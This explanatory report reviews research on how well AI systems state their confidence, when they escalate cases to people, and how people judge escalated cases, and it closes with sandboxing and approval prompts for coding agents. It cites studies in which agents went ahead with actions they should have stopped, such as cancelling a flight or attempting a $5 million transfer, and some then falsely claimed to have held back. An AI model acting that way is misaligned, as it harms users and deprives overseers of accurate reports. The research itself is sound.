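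To vary only the difficulty of the task, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was close. They checked the answers against official US life tables. When "close" meant within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was just under 10%. When it meant within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. The models' confidence therefore fell as the task got harder, but by much less than it should have.

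This pattern is bad for escalation because the hard cases are the ones a person should see. If a model is 25 points too confident on them, many can score above the threshold and not be escalated.

Michael and colleagues also found a large difference between types of model. Five were "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the life-expectancy questions, their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also gave finer-grained answers, which matters because a threshold can't divide a few hundred files that all score exactly 85%. The other models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases. The high correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence is mere imitation, though the life tables may have been in the models' training data. The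 averages across all the sets need caution because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or puzzles about physical objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

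They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer stated at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and one stated at 55% adds 0.30. The score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so the two systems in the earlier example would score differently, with 0.07 for system A and 0.09 for system B.

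Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It gave nearly all its answers with confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the result gives no reason to assume that a human reviewer will recognize doubtful answers better than the best models do.

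Small models are cheaper to run, but their stated confidence is unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the model's internal probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. A bank that runs its own small model can read those probabilities, and would do better to use them than to ask the model how confident it is.

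### What training does to confidence

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the confidence of one small model, Qwen3-8B, during such training on mathematics. Accuracy improved, but calibration error also increased, and average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Scores that close together can still rank answers correctly, but a small error in setting the threshold for referring cases to a person would send that person far too many cases or almost none.

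The reward encourages overconfidence. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, it earns 0.3 points on average whatever confidence it states, and there is no penalty for guessing wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds a second explanation. Nearly all of the many attempts sampled from a model before training ended with a high probability on the final answer. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing behaviours more common, and there were no well-calibrated attempts for it to strengthen.

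*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward by asking the model to state its confidence and subtracting the squared error of that figure. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 100% now lowers the reward by 0.7 points on average, while stating 30% lowers it by 0.21, the least possible. The paper proves that this reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. In its tests, the method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not used in training.

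That last result is encouraging because unfamiliar inputs are a known weakness. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models assess their own answers less well when inputs differ from those they have seen, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats such a change as a separate source of error in deciding which cases to pass on. For example, a bank might recalibrate its scores on last year's applicants. If a factory then closes and its former workers start applying, a score of 85% may no longer mean what it did, and the bank won't know until some of the loans have gone bad.

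### Stopping to ask

A bank can decide when to escalate a case by comparing a score with a threshold. A language model agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task, often has to decide for itself when to stop and ask for help. That ability is different from stating an accurate confidence percentage when asked.

Early results were poor. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, now outdated, on 20 question sets that included more than 35,000 questions with no proper answer. One question gave a drug's dose per kilogram and asked how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. They often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer even when their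 written reasoning had expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem has no solution, but their output does not report it.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks with consequences, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair were the same except for one detail that made it wrong to go ahead with the second, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two contradictory records. Across 17 models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both tasks in 59.5% of pairs.

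On the tasks where agents should have stopped, they behaved as follows.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The behavior in the second row does no direct damage, but it is still a failure of escalation because nobody learns that the task needs a decision. The behavior in the last row is rare but the most dangerous. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

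In most of these failures, the agent had the information it needed. When the problem appeared partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed had already received evidence of it from a tool. Agents also took no more care when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report.

Models that got better at completing tasks did not always get better at holding back when they should. Successive Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and successive Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it even as they got better at acting. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks where it should hold back (79.0%) than on tasks where it should act (76.5%).

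Language models wrote the tasks, and each agent tried each one only once. Half the tasks contained a reason to stop, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the results can't predict how many requests would reach a person in a real office.

Reasoning seems to have opposite effects in these studies. Michael and colleagues found that it was associated with better stated confidence, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored worst at the lowest reasoning setting they used. Yet reasoning training made the models in *AbstentionBench* less likely to decline to answer. One possible explanation is that a model can give a useful confidence estimate when asked but still fail to act on its doubts unprompted. If so, a designer should request a confidence score at each important step instead of relying on the agent to report its doubts. None of these studies compared the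 two approaches on the same tasks.

### When confidence is less reliable for some groups

Average results can hide a group for which escalation works badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five collections of images and text in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, models had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

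In all five datasets, average accuracy on the answered cases rose as the model answered fewer cases. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less, stayed the same or fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell. The model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

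Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 patients in one group and 40 of 100 in another. Answers with very low confidence are close to coin flips, so about half of them are wrong in either group. Suppose also that raising the confidence threshold removes five right and five wrong answers from the first group, and 20 of each from the second. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 90% to 94% in the first group and falls from 40% to 33% in the second. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups whose confidence scores, with wrong answers counted as negative, follow a bell curve or one of many similar symmetric shapes. Raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy for a group if the model starts above 50% and steadily reduces it if the model starts below 50%.

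These figures cover only the cases that the model answers. If doctors judged every escalated scan correctly, total errors would fall from 10 to 5 in the first group and from 60 to 40 in the second. The second group would still benefit from escalation, even though its members would face a higher error rate when the model decided alone. Whether escalation widens the gap overall therefore depends on how well people judge the escalated cases, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

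Whether escalation reduces harm also depends on how much escalation itself harms the person concerned. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model's uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data. At the bank, these might be recent immigrants, who would then wait in the queue more often and lose more vans.

Jones and colleagues tested one remedy, a training method that minimises the error of whichever group the model serves worst. It made accuracy much more equal across groups at full coverage, and every group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. The method requires data on each person's group during training, which a bank may not have. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust a trained classifier to meet limits on both unfairness and the share of cases it passes on. The adjustment needs only a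 sample of cases without known outcomes, which suits a bank that never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. For software that predicts quantities, such as income, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, propose requiring every group's predictions to improve as coverage falls, and give two training methods that reduce the gap between groups.

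*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most such work checks only broad groups and can miss smaller groups within them. It also proposes replacing the confidence threshold with a statistical test. The system would decline to decide for a subgroup when the evidence rules out both a consistent "yes" and a consistent "no", so a group would not lose automatic decisions merely because it was small.

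### Showing confidence to people

A confidence score that decides which cases go to a person can also be shown to that person. Without it, people have to judge from the answer itself, which they do poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. At separating right answers from wrong ones, the models' internal probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance (0.5). On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

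Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, and most participants had little knowledge of the subjects. A loan officer would know more about loans, but could still lose some information by reading a fluent paragraph instead of the model's confidence score.

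Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested the effect of adding a visual display of uncertainty to an AI's predictions. Their 445 participants each made 40 predictions about a person's income, credit risk or school results. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with the uncertainty display. The prediction alone improved accuracy a great deal. The display added a smaller improvement, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and did not slow people down. In a second experiment with 600 people, four designs of the display worked equally well.

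Two features of the study limit what a bank can learn from it. First, the researchers used the correct answers to ensure that the displayed uncertainty was of high quality, and nobody has the correct answer for a loan that is still undecided. Second, few participants were more accurate than the AI they were using. In the first experiment, seven of the 148 who saw uncertainty were, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the AI's predictions. Seeing the uncertainty helped people use the AI's advice better, but nearly all of them would have been at least as accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

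Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, examined what happens when an AI's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

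| Average stated confidence | "Misuse" rate (following wrong advice) | "Disuse" rate (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, the benefit fell by about 40%. Only 26% of people recognised the AI's overconfidence, and only 29% recognised its underconfidence.

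In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how the scores were wrong and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their final accuracy did not improve. Correcting a badly calibrated score may therefore be better than warning officers about it. The bank can correct the score using past data, with no extra work for the officers.

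*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI's confident judgements that statements were deceptive. A prediction that someone will default on a loan is also an unfavourable judgement, but loan officers may not share this reluctance to accept such judgements, because refusing loans is part of their job.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions and, after each one, could switch to the AI's answer. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each level of AI confidence, so many more were doubtful than usual. On the chosen cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and the workers, on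 their own, 65%.

In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, workers who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when confidence was high, as they should have. Their final accuracy was no better than that of workers who didn't see it, probably because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. The two seldom disagreed when the AI's confidence was high, so switching changed little, and when it was low, the workers' own answers were no better than the AI's. Some workers were also told the marital status of the person in each case, which the researchers had withheld from the AI, but this made no significant difference. The experiment had only nine workers in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

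The score changed behaviour mainly when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, workers relied on the AI about as much whether or not they saw the score. A bank that escalates only files scored below 80% would therefore show its officers the score only in the range where it made little difference.

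## Experiments in which people judge the cases a machine passed to them

The earlier examples used invented figures for the officers' accuracy on escalated files. A few experiments have measured how accurately people judge cases that a machine picked out for them.

### Wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind often set the cameras off, so about seven pictures in ten contain no animal. A model separated the empty pictures from the others, and passed a picture to a person when its score fell in a range where the model tended to be less accurate than people. At the setting the researchers chose, the model passed on about 1% of pictures, which would cut the human work from roughly 302 hours a month to 3.

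On pictures in general, individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time and the model 97%. Bondi and colleagues then chose 80 deferred pictures, exactly half of which the model had judged correctly, and asked 198 online participants whether each one contained an animal. Each participant judged 20 pictures under each of four conditions.

| What participants saw beside the picture | Accuracy |
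|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages that the researchers report.)

These participants were different people from the volunteers who had scored 96%, but the gap is still large. It supports the earlier warning that a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases does little to predict their accuracy on escalated ones.

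Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but this is a guess, because they did not record how long people spent. Participants also didn't know that the model had deferred all 80 pictures, so the message seemed to mark some as harder than others. The benefit may be hard to reproduce in a setting such as a bank's escalation queue, where every file would carry the same label.

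### When people and machines find the same cases hard

When participants could not see the model's prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the pictures the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The second figure is no better than guessing, since there were only two possible answers.

In a set of 100 deferred pictures, of which the model would get 50 right and 50 wrong, people correct about 25 of the model's errors. They also misjudge about 17 of the pictures that the model would have got right, so the net gain is 8. The pictures that the model gets wrong are also harder for people. If people were as accurate on those as on the others, they would correct 33 and the net gain would be 16, twice as large.

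In general, let *m* be the machine's accuracy on the escalated cases, *a* the person's accuracy where the machine is right and *b* the person's accuracy where it is wrong. The gain from escalating is

(1 − *m*) × *b* − *m* × (1 − *a*),

which is the errors the person corrects minus the errors the person introduces. A reviewer can be quite accurate overall and still produce no gain if most of that accuracy comes from cases the machine would have got right anyway.

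The result also depends on *m*, which the experimenters fixed at 50%. The model would have been right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred in testing. If people judged those pictures at the same two rates, they would be right on about 60%, and the gain would shrink from 8 points to 2.

Most of the model's mistakes were on pictures it did not pass to a person. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures, and it would have been wrong on about 550 of those. It was also wrong on 2.2% of the pictures it kept, or about 3,300, so even a perfect reviewer would have removed only about one error in seven.

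Some cases are hard for both people and models because of the case itself. Neither can identify an animal that is a few pixels on the horizon. People and models that look at the same picture also tend to rely on the same cues. A loan officer who phones an applicant's employer has evidence that the software never processed, so there is less reason to expect the officer to fail on the same files. An officer who only rereads the application is more like the participants in this experiment.

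### Why the model's prediction made people worse

Across the four conditions, participants were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the model by only 8 percentage points on average, and by 12 points when they were less sure of their own answer.

Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy more when the model was wrong than it raised their accuracy when the model was right. When the model was right, the gain was 5.1 points, because most people had already reached the same answer and few were left to persuade. When the model was wrong, people were divided, and seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

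When the model's predictions are right and wrong equally often, the losses from showing them outweigh the gains. At the same rates of influence, showing the predictions would help if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. Escalation tends to keep its accuracy on these cases low, because it selects the cases on which the model is least reliable.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated AI

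Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised January 2026) measured people's accuracy at every level of machine confidence to work out which cases to escalate. Participants judged whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers then calibrated. Participants saw this probability, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

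The analysis uses a function, *V*(*x*), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI assigns it a probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The designer should give the statement to a person whenever *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's accuracy. This is the learning-to-defer rule, with the person's accuracy measured while they can see the AI's assessment.

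In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The estimated function gives these values at four points.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were clearly more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and clearly less accurate outside that range. Averaged over all statements, accuracy was almost the same, at 73.5% for people and 73.3% for the AI.

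Someone who used the AI's assessment properly would do at least as well as the AI on average, because copying it would match its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants gave the AI's assessment roughly the right weight but fell short of this standard because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own evidence.

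In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
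| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Selective automation was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with the AI's help. Both differences are well beyond chance. Selective automation did better because it stopped people from overruling the AI where the AI was more accurate, and left them the cases where they could improve on it.

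The gap of 0.2 points between the top two policies is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). An assessment close to 50% conveys little information, so it gives people little reason to change their minds. The shape of *V* leads to the same conclusion. Suppose officers receive two files, which the software rates 45% and 65% likely to be repaid. If *V* is a straight line between those points, officers who see both figures will have the same average accuracy as officers who know only that the average is 55%. Exact figures raise accuracy only where *V* curves upwards, and it was almost straight between the two thresholds.

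Combining the AI's and the participants' judgments in a better way would not have added much either. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that used both the AI's probability and the participant's own, and it reached 75.3%. Combining judgments could help more in other settings. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the person and the machine each have one piece of the evidence and each is right half the time. Passing the case from one to the other doesn't improve the result, but a predictor that uses both pieces does better.

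The researchers' predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption was slightly wrong, because people without any AI assessment did 1.6 points better than the first stage had predicted. The statements on which the AI was confident were probably also easier for people, as in the Serengeti, though to a lesser degree.

A likely reason for the difference is that participants had evidence the AI lacked. In the first stage they reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, while GPT-4o could use none. A current model that searches the web would have the same sources, so people might lose their 12-point lead on the statements rated at 50%. The method would still work, but the bank or the fact-checking agency would have to measure *V* again with each new model.

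### Guidance after a disagreement

One small study found that a machine's view helped people a great deal on escalated cases. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a "guided deferral system" in which a language model reads a written spinal MRI report, estimates the probability of a particular narrowing in the spine, and gives its best reasons for and against. In a pilot study, they gave the model's 30 least certain predictions, roughly 5% of the test set, to 20 researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialize in spinal disorders.

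Each participant first answered alone. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on to the next report. If it differed, the participant read the model's guidance and could change the answer or keep it. All 20 participants became more accurate, and on average their final answers were more accurate than the model's. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

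This seems to conflict with the Serengeti result, but differences between the two experiments might explain why. Participants in the pilot answered before they saw the model's answer, so it could not shape their first reading of the report. They then received an argument that they could check against the text, whereas participants in the Serengeti experiment saw only a prediction. The accuracy of the two models on the chosen cases may also have differed, since Bondi and colleagues had set theirs at 50%, below the level at which predictions begin to help. Advice also helped in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, which could be because people answered first or because the AI was right 70% of the time.

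The fact-checking result lies between the other two. Participants saw the AI's prediction before answering, as with the wildlife pictures, but they saw it as a calibrated probability. A figure near 50% warns people not to rely on it, which the wildlife message "No animal present" does not do.

The pilot had no group that learned of the disagreement without reading any reasons, so some of the improvement may have come from being prompted to look again. The procedure also cannot correct a mistake that the participant and the model share, because the participant moves on when their answers match. Such mistakes will be common if people and machines tend to fail on the same cases.

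A designer could vary what people see from case to case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system by Ma and colleagues that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When the estimate favours the person, the system withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has answered. The cautious choice for the bank is to let officers record a view before they see the provisional refusal, which removes the risk found in the Serengeti experiment and keeps the benefit found in the pilot.

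### The mix of cases in the queue

Escalation also changes the mix of cases people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (August 2026) tested three deferral rules, including a plain confidence threshold, on a collection of chest X-rays in which only 3.2% of the training scans showed a collapsed lung. When the rules passed on about 10% of all scans (90% coverage), they passed on between 38% and 48% of the scans with this condition. If the scans awaiting a decision had the same mix as the training data, 100 deferred scans would include 12 to 16 collapsed lungs, compared with about three in 100 scans chosen at random.

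A good rule should defer rare classes more often, since a model trains on fewer examples of them and its predictions are less certain. A class can make up a much larger share of the deferred cases if it is rare in the training data but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing training examples of one class of galaxy pictures. Under two of the rules, that class then grew from about half of the deferred pictures to about 90%.

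In an experiment on how the mix of cases affects people's judgments, 226 online participants each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group received equal numbers of both kinds, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 90% that were not smooth. Participants were not told the proportions or which answers were right.

Accuracy was 75% when the two kinds of galaxy were equally common, and 65% and 66% in the two sets where one kind was much more common. People did worse on whichever kind was common. They recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the set and 62% when they made up nearly all of it. All three groups saw pictures from the same pools, so the pictures don't explain the difference. Accuracy did not change between the start and the end of the session, which makes fatigue an unlikely cause.

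Research on visual search would predict the opposite, that people would make most of their mistakes on the rare kind of galaxy. In the low-prevalence effect, people searching a series of images for a target miss it more often when it appears in no more than about a tenth of them, and they decide more quickly that it is absent. Pesenti and colleagues cite experiments by Wolfe and others in the laboratory and with trained airport screeners, and a study by Evans and others in breast cancer screening.

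Pesenti and colleagues think that expectations about the mix of answers explain their result better. Students taking a multiple-choice test grow suspicious after several identical answers in a row and change one that was correct. Someone who has just called twelve galaxies smooth may likewise feel that the next one should be different. The data contain some sign of this. In the lopsided groups, a switch from one answer to the other was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. Long runs had no such effect in the balanced group. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it suggests the explanation but does not establish it.

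Both effects could be real, because the two situations differ in what people expect and in whether they have to search. An airport screener knows that almost no bag contains a weapon and may stop looking carefully. The participants who judged galaxies had no reason to expect anything but an even mix, and they had nothing to search for because a galaxy fills the picture. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it implies that a new loan officer whose queue consists mostly of future defaulters would approve too many of them at first, and after a year might start to miss the few applicants who would repay.

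Either way, the deferral rule changes how accurately people judge the cases passed to them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the cases they receive may be unevenly distributed. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues withheld the AI's individual assessments, they told participants what share of the deferred statements was true. That policy performed well, but they did not compare it with one that did not disclose the share.

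### Choosing cases that suit people

A machine's low confidence in a case does not show that people will judge it well. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) used a model that learned both to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. The model classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. Together, the model and people classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone.

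In this experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and enjoyed the task more when the model delegated images to them, whether or not they knew it had. They attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task. The choice of images also contributed. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the comparison was with images drawn at random, so the participants who did better had also received images that the model predicted they would be good at. This selection is not a problem for a bank, because the learning-to-defer rule is meant to give officers files that suit them.

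In the Serengeti experiment, the model's score alone determined which pictures to defer, and people struggled with many of them. Hemmer and colleagues' model also took account of the person, and person and model together scored 9 points higher than the better of the two alone. The experiments used different tasks and images, so the selection method may not explain all of the difference in results.

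People are poor at choosing which cases to delegate. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes image-classification experiments in which people could hand images to an AI that was more accurate than they were. Delegating improved their results, but not to the level of the AI alone. Results were best when the AI instead passed the images it was uncertain about to people. People could in principle have beaten every other arrangement by delegating well, but they failed even when they tried hard, because they often misjudged the difficulty of hard images.

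### How far these results carry

Most of the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment, and a wrong answer about a galaxy or a Wikipedia statement hurt nobody. Professionals may do better, because they know more and their mistakes have consequences, but they may also have firmer expectations about which answers are common. Bondi and colleagues gave their survey to two people who worked with the Serengeti pictures, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The deferral message helped both, though the effects of the different messages followed a slightly different pattern than among the public.

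The researchers also chose the cases, and their choices affected the results. Bondi and colleagues fixed the model's accuracy at 50%, which made people look more useful than they would have been on the full set of deferred pictures. Pesenti and colleagues removed unclear pictures by hand and imposed a 90% share that arises only when the training data are badly unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to a real stream of work by drawing statements at random from a large database, but they first removed those without a clear answer, whereas a bank cannot remove its ambiguous applications.

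### What the meta-analyses add

A larger body of research compares people and AI working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

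On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI. In one, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In another, on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

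These averages mostly describe advice rather than escalation. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, including the one by Hemmer and colleagues. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI then used to assess a patient. The AI's assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote unaided. The average for the three was positive (0.22), but there were so few results that it could easily have been due to chance.

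Newer systems have not removed the shortfall, although the yearly averages in the first analysis rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, with small checks by the researchers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better partner (−0.35).

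This later analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. That is encouraging for escalation, but the finding is a correlation across very different experiments, and escalation divides up whole cases rather than parts of a task.

The fact-checking experiment shows how escalation could help even when people are less accurate than the AI overall. Across all statements, people without assistance were 69% accurate and the AI was 73% accurate. The first meta-analysis found that adding a person does harm in this situation. But on the statements the AI was least sure about, people were more accurate than the AI by 12 percentage points.

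## Experiments on people approving the actions of AI agents

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence determined which statements people saw, but software agents that ask for permission usually work differently. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Before some actions, the program stops and shows the user the proposed command. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the user can refuse it, approve it once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

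Approval prompts normally depend on the type of action, regardless of how uncertain the model is. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the internet, and anything outside those limits needs approval. The user therefore has to approve a harmless download, but Codex can make a bad edit to a file inside the sandbox without approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user with a prompt. When a second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead, it approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

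The second arrangement is much closer to escalation, although a request goes to a person after a rejection rather than after a low confidence score. Someone who answers all 720 prompts has to look for a few bad requests among hundreds of good ones, while someone who answers three sees only requests that another reviewer has already rejected. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

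### One dangerous command among routine ones

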